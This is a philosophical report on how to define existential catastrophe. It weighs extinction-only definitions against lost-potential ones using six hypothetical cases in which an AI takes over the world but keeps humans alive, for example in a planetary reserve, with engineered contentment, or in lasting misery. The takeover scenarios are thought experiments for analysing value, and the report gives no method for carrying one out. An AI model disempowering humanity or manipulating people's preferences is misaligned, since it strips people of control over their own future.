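Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four separate parts. Scientists would study the causes and likelihood of global catastrophes and of human extinction. Philosophers would study whether extinction is good or bad and which forms of society are good or bad. Researchers could then estimate the chance that an AI will kill everyone without first agreeing on what humanity ought to become. Scientists can observe *Homo sapiens*, an existing species, and ask its members what future they want. Cremer and Kemp also expect more agreement about extinction than about lost potential, because people with many different moral views have reasons to oppose extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth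 Finneron-Burns, for example, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, and gives no weight to the people who would never be born.

Their argument is strongest for Case 1. Someone who has never wanted humanity to settle other galaxies may see little loss in a healthy population that stays on Earth, and an extinction-only definition does not force that person to call it a catastrophe. The argument is weaker for Case 5, since hardly anyone would approve of a world in which most lives are worse than no life. Cremer and Kemp's scheme has a place for such cases, because they suggest that philosophers begin by identifying dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which should be easier than agreeing on an ideal future. Their proposal is mainly about how to organise research, so someone could accept it and still believe that some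 futures with survivors are as bad as extinction.

Greaves notes that some people think an early end to humanity would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals. These people may still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe in the broad sense. An extinction-only definition would then include an event they consider good and leave out one they consider catastrophic.

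The public already understands the word "extinction", but this helps only if writers distinguish it from "existential catastrophe". According to Cremer and Kemp, the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Specialists do this too. ÓhÉigeartaigh carefully distinguishes the two terms and limits his review to what he calls the simpler question of "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?", but he later describes Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential catastrophe from AI as the likelihood of extinction.

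### Extinction that comes late

The main objection to an extinction-only definition is that it can date a catastrophe far too late. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of the locked-in regime, the definition counts the supervolcano that later kills everyone as the catastrophe, instead of the regime's takeover.

Case 1 has the same problem on a much longer timescale. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, though by then humans may have adapted or spread to other places. The people in the reserve cannot spread, because the AI owns everywhere else. Unless it moves them or shields the planet, they will die out while other stars are still shining. Their extinction will be premature by Greaves's standard, since physics would have allowed humanity to last longer. Under an extinction-only definition, Case 1 therefore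 includes an existential catastrophe, but it occurs billions of years after the takeover, when no human can do anything about it.

A defender could answer that the takeover caused the extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's wording covers any event that "causes" the end of our descendants, and the AI did block every route off the planet. This answer would date the catastrophe correctly, but it makes the verdict depend on events absurdly far in the future. If the AI moved the reserve to a younger star in the year three billion, the takeover would no longer be an existential catastrophe, even though the generations before the move had lived exactly the same lives. A time limit such as Greenblatt's removes this dependence, but only because the takeover then doesn't count as causing extinction in the relevant sense, so the original objection still applies.

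A more promising approach is to accept the narrow scope, follow Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to say "extinction risk", and name the other outcomes separately, such as "permanent disempowerment" or "mass suffering". This suits a government warning or a newspaper report because the audience learns what would happen to them. It also gives the reserve and the suffering world different names, as it should, whereas a single broad term could cover both.

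Separate names do not help us compare outcomes, however. Greaves wants a broader concept because some outcomes with survivors seem about as bad as extinction. Her examples include a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level forever, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. Someone with a fixed budget might be able to reduce the chance of either an asteroid strike or a takeover that ends in the reserve. To choose between them, they would need to know how much worse the asteroid strike is, which means putting a value on the lives in the reserve and on everything the AI prevented.

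## Valuing a future in which humans survive without control

Comparing the asteroid strike with the reserve requires a scale that covers both. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in the research group Forethought's *Better Futures* series, defines one using gambles. It assigns extinction a value of 0, provided that nothing of moral value replaces humanity, and the best future humanity could feasibly reach a value of 1. This report uses 100 instead of 1 to make the numbers easier to read. The value of any other future is set by the gamble between those two outcomes that would be exactly as good. Someone who thinks the reserve is as good as a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction values it at 60. Someone who thinks it is as good as a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction values it at 1.

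The scale measures how good futures are, not which gambles people ought to take. *No Easy Eutopia* notes in a footnote that a person might think a gamble is better and still think it very wrong to take such a large risk on other people's behalf. Zero on the scale is only a reference point. Greaves similarly defines the value of humanity's future as whatever an immediate, painless extinction would remove, so nobody has to decide whether an empty universe is good or bad in itself.

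### Is twice as much twice as good?

The value of the reserve depends mainly on whether value grows in proportion to resources. If it does, a million planets of flourishing people are a million times as good as one. Total utilitarianism implies this, because it holds that the value of a future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it.

The reserve would hold a tiny fraction of the human life that Bostrom estimates is possible. He calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it will hold at least 10^16 lives of normal length. The reserve has ten times as many people, so over the same period it would hold 10^17 lives, or about 10^19 years of life. Bostrom's lower bound for biological human life in the accessible universe is 10^34 years, a million billion times as much. If future minds run mainly on computers,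 his lower bound rises to 10^54 years of experience, which is about 10^35 times what the reserve would hold.

The case for proportionality is that a life seems no less valuable when other people are living good lives far away. A child born on a distant planet would enjoy her childhood just as much if a billion other planets were already full of people. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this kind of value separable, meaning each region of space and time adds to the total independently of the others.

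The case against valuing futures in proportion to their resources begins with a future called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, the Earth is a natural paradise, and there is very little animal suffering. But this civilisation occupies only the solar system. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than having common-sense utopia for certain, which many people would find absurd.

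A future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value can still be a very good place to live. Moorhouse makes this point in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, warning that such fractions wrongly suggest something barren or hollow. The joy and freedom in common-sense utopia would be real and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far. Likewise, the reserve's value of 1 measures how far it falls short of what was possible, and is compatible with ten billion excellent lives.

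### Value that levels off

Someone who rejects the gamble might conclude that value has a ceiling, so that additional good lives add less and less. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought essay, gives a general form of this view: value is a function of total well-being that always rises but never passes a fixed limit. A simple curve with this shape is

V = 100 × n / (n + k)

where n is the number of good lives and k is the number of lives at which value reaches 50. The reserve, with 10^17 lives, is worth 60 if k is about 6.7 × 10^16. The best future, with at least 10^32 lives, is then worth almost exactly 100. But if k is a thousand times larger, the value of the reserve drops to about 0.15. So the reserve scores 60 only if value starts to level off at roughly the number of lives that one planet can hold, and it is hard to see why morality should have a ceiling there.

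*Beyond Existential Risk* defends a ceiling by appeal to intuition, although it ultimately rejects using this idea to justify focusing exclusively on existential risk. According to common sense, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a gamble with a 0.1% chance of a better future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction, however good that future would be. This intuition gives only limited support for valuing common-sense utopia at 60, because rejecting the gamble shows only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1. To value it at 60, a person must also reject the gamble when the chance of the best future is 59%.

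In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, converted to a scale of 100, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.01 if value is unbounded and 80 if it has a ceiling. The reserve should score lower than that utopia on either view, because it has a tenth of the population and its people cannot leave and have no say in the largest decisions.

They also argue that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe would make no practical difference. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and it may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. If so, humanity adds only a tiny part of the total value, and the value curve is almost straight over such a small interval. Twice as many good human lives would therefore add almost exactly twice as much value, as on the proportional view.

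A defender of the ceiling can avoid this result by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. But the value of saving humanity then depends on which beings count as part of humanity's contribution, and Moorhouse and MacAskill show that such views can prefer a prospect that gives the universe worse odds. They consider this a major problem, and it is a serious one for a theory meant to rank futures impartially. It matters less to someone who never tried to value the universe as a whole and who cares about the human future roughly as people care about their own country or family.

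Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who defends something close to that attitude. Adams treats the future of humanity as "a vast project" that people share across generations. It includes the search for a juster society, science, the arts, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. Much of this project survives in the reserve, where people can study physics and raise families, and their history continues without a break. They cannot explore space or decide humanity's course, so the project has lost much of its scope, but it is far from over. Adams's view therefore supports a value well above 1, though it includes no method for calculating that value.

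*Beyond Existential Risk* judges a similar future more harshly. It describes a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of near-zero value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as humans have conserved giant pandas. The paper classifies this outcome as an existential catastrophe. But the near-zero value is an assumption of the example, so the example cannot persuade someone who thinks that ten billion good lives and the continuation of human history are most of what matters.

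### Would the loss be bad for anyone?

Person-affecting views, which count only effects on particular people, also seem to favour the reserve. On such a view, the people who would have lived in other galaxies lose nothing, because they never exist. Extinction is bad for the ten billion people it kills, who would live out their lives in the reserve. The takeover is not obviously worse for later generations in the reserve either, because they probably would not have been born if humanity had stayed free.

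Bostrom argues that even someone with this view should care about resources. With advanced enough technology, people need not die of old age, because medicine could keep repairing their bodies or their minds could run on computers. The amount of life a person can have then depends on how much matter and energy they control. A software mind could get the same amount of experience from the same resources by running slowly for a very long time or quickly for a shorter time. If the ten billion people alive at the takeover divided Bostrom's 10^54 years of experience equally, each would get 10^44 years. In the reserve, they have to share one planet with each other and any children they choose to have.

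This argument works against the reserve only if the additional years keep their value. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that lifetime well-being may grow more slowly than lifespan. Someone might care a great deal about reaching the age of 1,000 and very little about reaching a trillion. They might also doubt that the person who reached a trillion would still be them in any sense that mattered. If so, the reserve could give its first inhabitants most of what they want from the future, and 60 would be a reasonable value. But if each extra year is as good as the last, the reserve is worth almost as little on a person-affecting view as on the proportional view.

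How long the arrangement lasts matters to both views, but in different ways. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that each year of delay in settling the universe means an extremely large number of lives are never lived, but that standard utilitarians should still put safety ahead of speed. In his later paper, he calls even a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the time available. So if value is proportional to resources, keeping humans in a reserve for a million years and then letting them out would lose very little value. But the people alive at the takeover would spend the rest of their lives there unless they lived long enough to leave.

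### When one ingredient is missing

Case 4 has enough resources and lacks only novelty, so its value depends on how the ingredients of a good future combine. If their values add, the total loses only what novelty would have contributed, but if they multiply, a novelty score near zero brings the whole total close to zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill favour multiplying scores to model how a single flaw could remove most of a future's value. In their essay's example, five scores lie between 0.87 and 0.99 and a sixth is 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02. If the low score represents novelty, the same civilisation in Case 4 is worth 78 by averaging and 2 by multiplying.

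They also work through a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so the average future is worth 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others is worth 0.48, while one better than three-quarters of them is worth only 0.034, about 7% as much.

To support the model, they compare the future with personal wealth, which is distributed roughly as one would expect if many factors multiplied together. They also describe a person who has a good job, good relationships and good health but severe depression, and whose well-being may be much closer to the median than to the best lives. The second comparison is more relevant, because the factors that help someone make money are weak evidence about things that are good in themselves. But not every ingredient works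 like depression, which spoils the enjoyment of almost everything else. A person with no interest in music can still have an excellent life, and a lack of novelty could resemble either case. The result also depends on how finely one divides the ingredients, since each additional factor below 1 makes the product smaller.

Different accounts of well-being give different answers for Case 4. Suppose the AI erases everyone's memories each night, so that nobody is bored. On hedonism, which counts only good and bad experiences, little is missing from an individual day. On an objective-list account, which also counts things like knowledge and friendship, people who can never learn anything lasting have lost a great deal. If well-being is getting what one wants, the answer depends on whether people still want anything new. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that diversity might matter for the civilisation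 as a whole, in which case a future of almost identical lives could lose nearly all its value even if each life were excellent.

Two other flaws they describe closely match Cases 2 and 3. A society might preserve early 21st-century values and miss vast moral progress, as in Case 3. It might also engineer people's preferences so that they are satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". The contentment of the altered humans in Case 2 would then be poor evidence of how good their future was. But these examples only show that a flaw could be severe. Someone who thinks present-day values are already mostly right can give Case 3 a high score without rejecting the multiplicative model.

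### What the AI does with everything else

In Case 1, the AI is stipulated to do nothing of moral value elsewhere. Without that stipulation, its other activities could matter far more than the reserve, which was a millionth of a billionth of Bostrom's lower figure. If value is proportional to resources and the AI used a billionth of the universe to support minds with lives as good as human lives, those minds would contribute about a million times as much value as all the people on Earth.

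Whether an AI could produce such value depends partly on consciousness. Bostrom describes a future in which machines without experiences replace biological minds. It would be wealthy and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to benefit. Greaves allows that an AI that had experiences, or created beings that did, could put the same resources to good use. *No Easy Eutopia* goes further, allowing in a footnote that a society run by AI systems could be near-best if they arrived at the right moral view and acted on it.

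Some people would still see such a future as a loss. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse distinguishes a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures carry on recognisably human values, from the "Worthy Successor" idea, which he associates with Dan Faggella. People drawn to the "Worthy Successor" idea expect a great future to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps even in who lives in it. Someone who holds the "humanity forever" view might think an AI civilisation lacked what people now care about, even if it engaged in serious moral reflection and did nothing humans would find offensive.

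The first view is easier to defend for particular human goods, such as our languages and traditions, than for well-being in general. If an AI civilisation contained friendship and delight, we would need a further argument to show that these were worthless because the friends were machines. But even if such goods could have value, they may be unlikely to arise. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than almost any others, so an AI that was not aiming at value would be unlikely to produce much of what was possible. Their evidence includes a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These reports are weak evidence about the minds an AI might build, but they suggest that some experiences may be much better than others, and therefore that the number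 of conscious minds is a poor guide to the value of an AI's future.

### Suffering against happiness

The AI could also fill the universe with misery. Case 5 considers misery on Earth, where most survivors have lives worse than no life. The value of the survivors' future is then negative unless the happiness of the remaining few outweighs the suffering of the rest. The more weight we give to suffering, the more happiness that would take.

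Suppose that, even in the reserve, one person in ten has a life as bad as each of the other nine lives is good. If happiness and suffering count equally, the total for every ten people is 9 − 1, or +8. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the total is 9 − 10, or −1, and this world is worse than an empty one. The total becomes negative once suffering counts more than nine times as much. Animal suffering could also change the result, because the people of the reserve might continue to farm animals, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the suffering in today's animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being.

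If suffering takes very strong priority, the future that counts as 100 on the scale might also be worse than extinction, because a civilisation spread across billions of galaxies would almost certainly contain some misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill find a related problem in views that cap goods and bads separately. If common-sense utopia in a single star system is at least halfway to the cap on goods, then by symmetry an equal quantity of bads is at least halfway to the cap on bads. One star system's worth of misery would then stop a flourishing universe from being even half as good as it could have been.

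Adding up goods and bads before applying the ceiling avoids this, but oddly implies that if a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of suffering cancelled out, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make the whole future mostly great. Abandoning the ceiling avoids both problems but means accepting the gamble on a tiny chance of the best future. Every option here has implausible results, which is a reason to check whether a verdict changes under different values.

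### Assumed values for the cases

The calculations in the following sections use the values below. They are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic, and nobody has measured them.

| Outcome | If value follows resources | If value lies mainly in people living well |
|---|---|---|
| A full good future | 100 | 100 |
| Extinction followed by valueless AI activity | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1, the reserve | 1 | 60 |
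| Case 5, suffering | −50 | −50 |

The −50 means that extinction would be as good as a gamble with a one-third chance of the full good future and a two-thirds chance of Case 5. This number fits the right-hand column better. In the left-hand column, where value strictly follows resources, misery on one planet counts for as little as happiness on one planet unless suffering has extra weight. Reaching −50 there requires either giving suffering much greater weight or assuming the larger version of Case 5, in which the AI creates miserable people on other worlds as well. In both columns, the important point is that the number is negative, which means Case 5 is worse than extinction.

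If Bostrom's estimates are right and value is exactly proportional to resources, a value of 1 for the reserve is far too high, and even one billionth would be too high. But lowering the value from 1 to one billionth would only raise the loss from 99 to 99.999999999 out of 100, and a loss of 99 is already "most" of the value in the ordinary sense. The change would matter to someone deciding how much effort to spend on turning an extinction into a reserve, because it would make the benefit a billion times smaller. If the reserve were worth 60 instead, the loss would be 40, which is not most of the value.

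Averaging the two columns would be arbitrary, as Moorhouse and MacAskill explain. A person who finds both equally plausible could average 1 and 60 and value the reserve at 30.5, but this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on both views, simply because both give it 100 points. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. With the endpoints fixed at 0 and 100, that discovery alone would have reduced the weight of the proportional view to less than a billionth of what it had been, in choices about things of a known size. The two plausible alternatives they examine both give that view more weight, but lead to different conclusions about which risks are worth taking. It is safer to keep the columns separate and see which verdicts hold in both.

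## Applying a definition based on lost potential

Most specialists define existential catastrophe by how much of humanity's potential an event destroys, so their verdicts depend heavily on the value of the reserve, which is 1 on one view and 60 on the other. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a 2013 paper, he changed the second half to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" matters because a future with vast industry and advanced technology could still contain nothing worth wanting.

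Ord's shorter definition has the same purpose. He explains that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In a 2019 talk, Ord called one such future "a world in chains" and gave the example of an oppressive totalitarian regime that keeps itself in power indefinitely.

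### Bostrom's classes and flawed realization

In 2002, Bostrom listed three classes of disaster besides the sudden extinctions he called bangs. In a crunch, human life continues but people can never develop into "posthumans" with far greater capacities. One of his examples, which is close to Case 2, is a world government that stops progress and protects itself with surveillance or mind control, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In a shriek, the future contains only a narrow range of what was desirable. For example, one uploaded person might become vastly more intelligent than everyone else, stop others from following and remake the world to suit themselves. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation drifts slowly and irrevocably away from everything we value.

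Bostrom's 2013 paper sorted the disasters again, this time by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the best technology that anyone could feasibly build. The four classes are:

- human extinction, which happens before maturity;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity;
- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed";
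- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Flawed realization is the class that best fits an AI that keeps humans alive. It requires an outcome to be both dismally and irremediably flawed. "Dismally" means that only a small part of the attainable value is realised, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw later. Permanently losing access to one galaxy out of four billion would be irremediable but far from dismal. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for ten years would be dismal, but Bostrom classed it as an "endurable" disaster because humanity could eventually recover.

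The reserve might be either a flawed realization or a permanent stagnation, depending on whether "humanity" includes the AI. If it does, humanity has reached technological maturity and used it badly. If it doesn't, humanity may have stagnated, because the people in the reserve may never get the AI's mature technology. Both classes are existential catastrophes, so the verdict is the same either way. In other cases, the verdict depends heavily on who belongs to humanity. Any verdict also depends on how large the loss is, whether it is permanent, and who judges the value of what remains.

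### Whose potential?

Bostrom and Ord differ slightly on whose potential counts. Bostrom refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes any intelligent successor. Ord refers to "humanity" because, as quoted in a Convergence Analysis post about his definition, humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. He wants the word to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

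An AI that takes over the world is intelligent and comes from Earth, so it belongs to Bostrom's group, but it belongs to Ord's only if it responds to moral reasons. An AI might fully understand moral arguments without any of them affecting what it does, in which case it would presumably not qualify.

Case 1 as described is still an existential catastrophe if the AI counts as Earth-originating intelligent life. The AI puts the rest of the universe to no valuable use, so if value is proportional to resources, the total is still 1 out of 100. But if the AI filled the rest of the universe with conscious minds whose lives were together worth 70, Earth-originating intelligent life would have realised 71 out of 100, and it would be hard to call the loss drastic. If only humans and their biological descendants count, that same universe is an existential catastrophe, because 99 out of 100 has been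 lost.

One way to avoid the problem would be to define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the potential for value anywhere in the universe. Convergence Analysis rejects this definition for much the same reason that Greaves left alien civilisations out of hers, adding that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans are gone. It prefers to speak of the potential of humanity "or its descendants" to cause morally valuable outcomes, and accepts the strange consequence that, in theory, an existential catastrophe might not be bad at all. The takeover that creates 70 units of good lives would be close to an example, if an AI is not a descendant.

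Someone who cares about good lives wherever they occur should prefer Bostrom's boundary, because the narrower one puts some very good futures in the same category as the asteroid. The narrower boundary is right for someone who thinks a great future must carry on recognisably human values. On that view, losing the human share is a disaster whatever the AI builds.

### How large, and for how long?

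Neither "drastic" nor "dismally" has a numerical threshold. Convergence Analysis suggests setting it at "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. This vagueness matters little in Case 1, because a loss of 99 out of 100 meets any reasonable threshold and a loss of 40 is less than half.

A loss of 40 is still terrible, since the scale is constructed so that it is exactly as bad as a 40% chance of painless extinction in place of the best feasible future. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks why we should care only about "drastic" losses once we count catastrophes other than extinction as existential. This is a good objection to spending all one's effort on existential risk, but it is less troubling for the definition, since things outside a category can still be important. In the introduction to his book, Ord calls the risks he covers diverse but "exclusive", and sets aside many important ones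 that fall short.

Whether a loss is permanent depends on the timescale. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies beyond humanity's reach each year, so humanity would lose only about one part in 5,000 of them if a reserve lasted a million years. But Bostrom noted in 2002 that a delay that is brief for humanity can be permanent for the people now alive. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world could be an existential disaster if it came eighty years from now, because almost all of them would have died by then. He called this a "profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is valuable, and did not try to solve it.

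The permanence condition also excludes some temporary horrors. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, in the 21st century, creates and tortures more people than are expected to live after 2200. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, this removes as much expected value as extinction would, but humanity's prospects in 2201 are as good as they ever were.

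Greaves distinguishes two senses in which such a loss could be permanent. If we always calculate the value of humanity's future from the 2020s onwards, the tortured lives always count towards the total, so the loss is permanent. If we instead calculate only the value still to come at each date, the loss has disappeared by 2201. Only requiring permanence in the second sense excludes the sadist example, which Greaves admits is unrealistic. She includes permanence in the definition she eventually prefers because the cases people actually worry about reduce value throughout the future.

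In Case 5, if the AI's mistaken care made ten billion people miserable for a century and humans then regained everything, a potential-based definition would not count the takeover as an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives great weight to suffering may reasonably think that the permanence condition excludes some of the worst things that could happen. A defender can reply that "existential catastrophe" was never meant to cover every kind of moral disaster. That is true, but a term that excludes such disasters is less useful for deciding what to prevent first.

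### Who judges the value?

Bostrom thought that some futures would count as shrieks on most reasonable interpretations of "desirable". Reasonable people could disagree widely about others. In an example from the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on dystopia, everyone permanently has the quality of life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Many people would be delighted with this, but it might count as a dystopia under classical utilitarianism, because a world optimised for good experiences would be enormously better. A world run entirely by unconscious machines would be a catastrophe under many moral theories, but perhaps not under those focused mainly on suffering.

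The inhabitants' opinion is not a reliable test either. Ord classifies dystopias as undesired, enforced or desired, according to whether none, some or most of the people in them want them. The entry uses an example from the writer Scott Alexander to show how an undesired dystopia could exist. A society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but none can safely be the first to disobey.

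If Case 2 is a dystopia, it is a desired one, because the AI has engineered the survivors' contentment. The people they were before the change seem to be better judges of it. In Case 3, people in the 2020s would naturally approve of a world run on their own values, but their wiser descendants, who have to live in it, would be the better judges. No rule that always trusts the people before, or always trusts the people after, works for both cases. In each case the AI fixed or corrupted the process by which people come to judge, and the more trustworthy opinion is the one it did not interfere with.

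Cremer and Kemp's worry about a small group building its own ideal into the definition applies fully here, because someone has to say what "desirable" means. Ord's wording leaves that to whichever moral theory turns out to be right. This keeps the definition neutral, but two people can apply it correctly, as far as either can tell, and reach opposite verdicts.

### Verdicts on the six cases

The table again separates the two views of value. "Humanity" is assumed to include the AI, which makes no difference where the AI does nothing of value.

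| Case | If value follows resources | If value lies mainly in people living well | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The reserve | Yes | Doubtful, probably no | Whether ten billion good lives are most of what was attainable |
| 2. Altered humans | Yes | Doubtful | Whether contentment that the AI engineered is good for people |
| 3. Fixed values | Only if present-day values are badly wrong | Only if present-day values are badly wrong | How much moral progress was still to come |
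| 4. One missing value | Yes if values multiply, no if they average | Yes if values multiply, no if they average | Whether a life without novelty can be good |
| 5. Suffering | Yes | Yes | Little, provided that the misery is permanent |
| 6. A way out | Depends on the chance of escape and on what "potential" means | Doubtful, as in Case 1 | Whether an unlikely recovery is a "feasible" one |

Case 5 is the only firm "yes" in both columns. Its value is below zero, so the loss exceeds the full potential value, yet an extinction-only definition excluded it. Case 1 is a clear existential catastrophe if value scales with resources. For anyone who values the reserve at 60, the loss is hard to call "drastic" and the result is clearly not "dismal".

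In Case 3, people permanently lose the chance to act on whatever they would have learnt about how to live. This loss could be large even if someone is satisfied with present-day values. People in most earlier centuries were also satisfied with theirs, and most readers would consider a world that permanently enforced the values of 1500 a dystopia.

### Three readings of "potential"

Settling Case 6 requires a more exact definition of potential. In an endnote, Ord considered some options but declined to define precisely how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves examines three readings and tests them with an imagined dictatorship. Its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. Her example is a more exact version of Example B, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's dictatorship with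 a slight chance of escape, and Case 6 has the same structure with a milder ruler.

#### The best future still possible

On one reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future it could still reach. A person who skips a party may permanently lose the chance of a life with someone they would have met there. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because a future that was once impossible cannot become possible later.

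This definition goes wrong in Case 6 because it ignores the probability of escape. The best possible future is worth 100 before the takeover and still worth 100 afterwards, because humans might regain control and settle the stars. So no potential has been lost, whether the chance of escape is 30%, 1% or one in a billion. If the last chance disappears a thousand years later, the whole catastrophe counts as happening on that day, although humanity's prospects had been almost hopeless since the takeover.

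Greaves adds the more exotic difficulty that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in its place. If that counts as a possible future, then even the asteroid doesn't destroy humanity's potential.

The natural fix is to count only realistic possibilities. But a possibility is realistic only if it is probable enough, so this reintroduces probabilities. If a future must have at least a 5% chance to count, the takeover in Case 6 is a catastrophe when the chance of escape is 4.9% and no loss at all when it is 5.1%. Such a small difference in probability should not matter that much, and the obvious solution is to weight each future by its probability.

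#### Expected value

That weighting gives the second reading, on which potential is the expected value of humanity's future. If value is proportional to resources, Case 6 is worth about 2 out of 100 with a 1% chance of the full good future, and about 31 with a 30% chance. The 1% version is a drastic loss if humanity's prospects had been good. Whether the 30% version is also a drastic loss depends on how good they had been.

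On this reading, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out, Example B can contain two catastrophes in a row. Humanity loses most of the expected value when the regime takes power, and most of what is left if the chance of escape later disappears. If people do escape, they have had a catastrophe followed by what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, a large gain in expected value. (They took "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.)

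#### Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can

The third reading, also from Ord's endnote, is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. It has some appeal because we often say that people have potential even when we expect them to waste it, as with a gifted student who never studies.

Greaves rejects this reading on the grounds that many existential catastrophes worry us because we do not expect humanity to act well. For example, if we assume that humanity does the best it can, we are already assuming that a permanent dictatorship will not occur.

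Her objection is strong when the rulers are human. The dictators are part of humanity, and the best thing they could do is resign. So a dictatorship with an unbreakable hold on its subjects would not reduce humanity's potential in this sense, which is absurd. If an AI rules, the verdict depends largely on whether the AI belongs to "humanity". If it doesn't, the people in Case 1 can behave perfectly and still never leave the reserve, and the third reading correctly counts the takeover as a catastrophe. If it does, the best that "humanity" could do includes the AI handing back the universe or filling it with wonderful lives. In that case no takeover by a capable AI could destroy humanity's potential, however badly the AI was going to behave. Anyone who adopts Bostrom's broad boundary therefore has a particular reason to avoid this reading.

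Under the third reading, the verdict in Case 6 depends on why escape is unlikely. If humans can regain control only if the AI happens to break down, which they cannot influence, then even perfect conduct leaves them with a 1% chance, and the loss is drastic. But if a sustained joint effort by everyone would almost certainly succeed, and the chance is 1% only because people are so unlikely to cooperate for that long, then humanity's potential is nearly intact. Distinguishing the two versions has some value, because people in the second can learn from it that their future depends on what they do. But the third reading is a misleading measure of how bad the takeover was, because their future will almost certainly be just as limited as in the first version.

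### Is potential a separate idea?

Greaves concludes that nothing is wrong in principle with defining existential catastrophe by lost potential, but that the only satisfactory reading of "potential" makes the definition equivalent to one based on expected value. She thinks talking about expected value from the start would be less confusing. She says she offers no watertight argument for this, and a defender of potential has at least three replies.

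One option is to treat permanence as a fact that people may be unsure about. The takeover is then an existential catastrophe if and only if humanity never escapes from the dictatorship. If the chance of escape is 1% on the day of the takeover, the takeover is about 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves makes this point about definitions based on the value that humanity actually loses, but it can also apply to a definition based on potential. In the 30% version of Case 6, the figure would be 70%, if the reserve is bad enough to count when nobody escapes.

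This reply removes much of the oddness that Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in Example B. If humanity escapes, people who called the takeover a catastrophe will have made a reasonable but mistaken judgement. The reply also preserves the reason to prevent such regimes, because a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe is a very large existential risk. Its disadvantage is that nobody living under the regime could ever be quite certain that the catastrophe had happened.

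A second reply is that the two definitions measure loss against different baselines. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares humanity's future with the most optimistic one it could reach, while an expected-value definition compares it with what humanity could expect beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 10% chance of a future worth 100 and will otherwise end up with nothing, so its expected value is 10. An AI then takes over and gives humanity a permanent future worth 12. Expected value has risen slightly, so there has been no catastrophe on the expected-value definition. But humanity has permanently lost 88 of the 100 it could have achieved, which looks like a flawed realization on Bostrom's definition.

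So the two ideas can give different verdicts, at least if potential means the best future with a realistic chance. It is less clear whether this helps the defender. Cotton-Barratt and Ord regard the comparison with the best case as a drawback, because it counts every failure to achieve something wonderful as a catastrophe. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, they find it more natural to call this a missed opportunity than a catastrophe lasting billions of years. In the example, too, people offered the choice in advance would have some reason to prefer the AI's 12 to their own 10% chance. But they would also have lost a real possibility of doing much better than anyone expected, and "potential" is the ordinary word for that.

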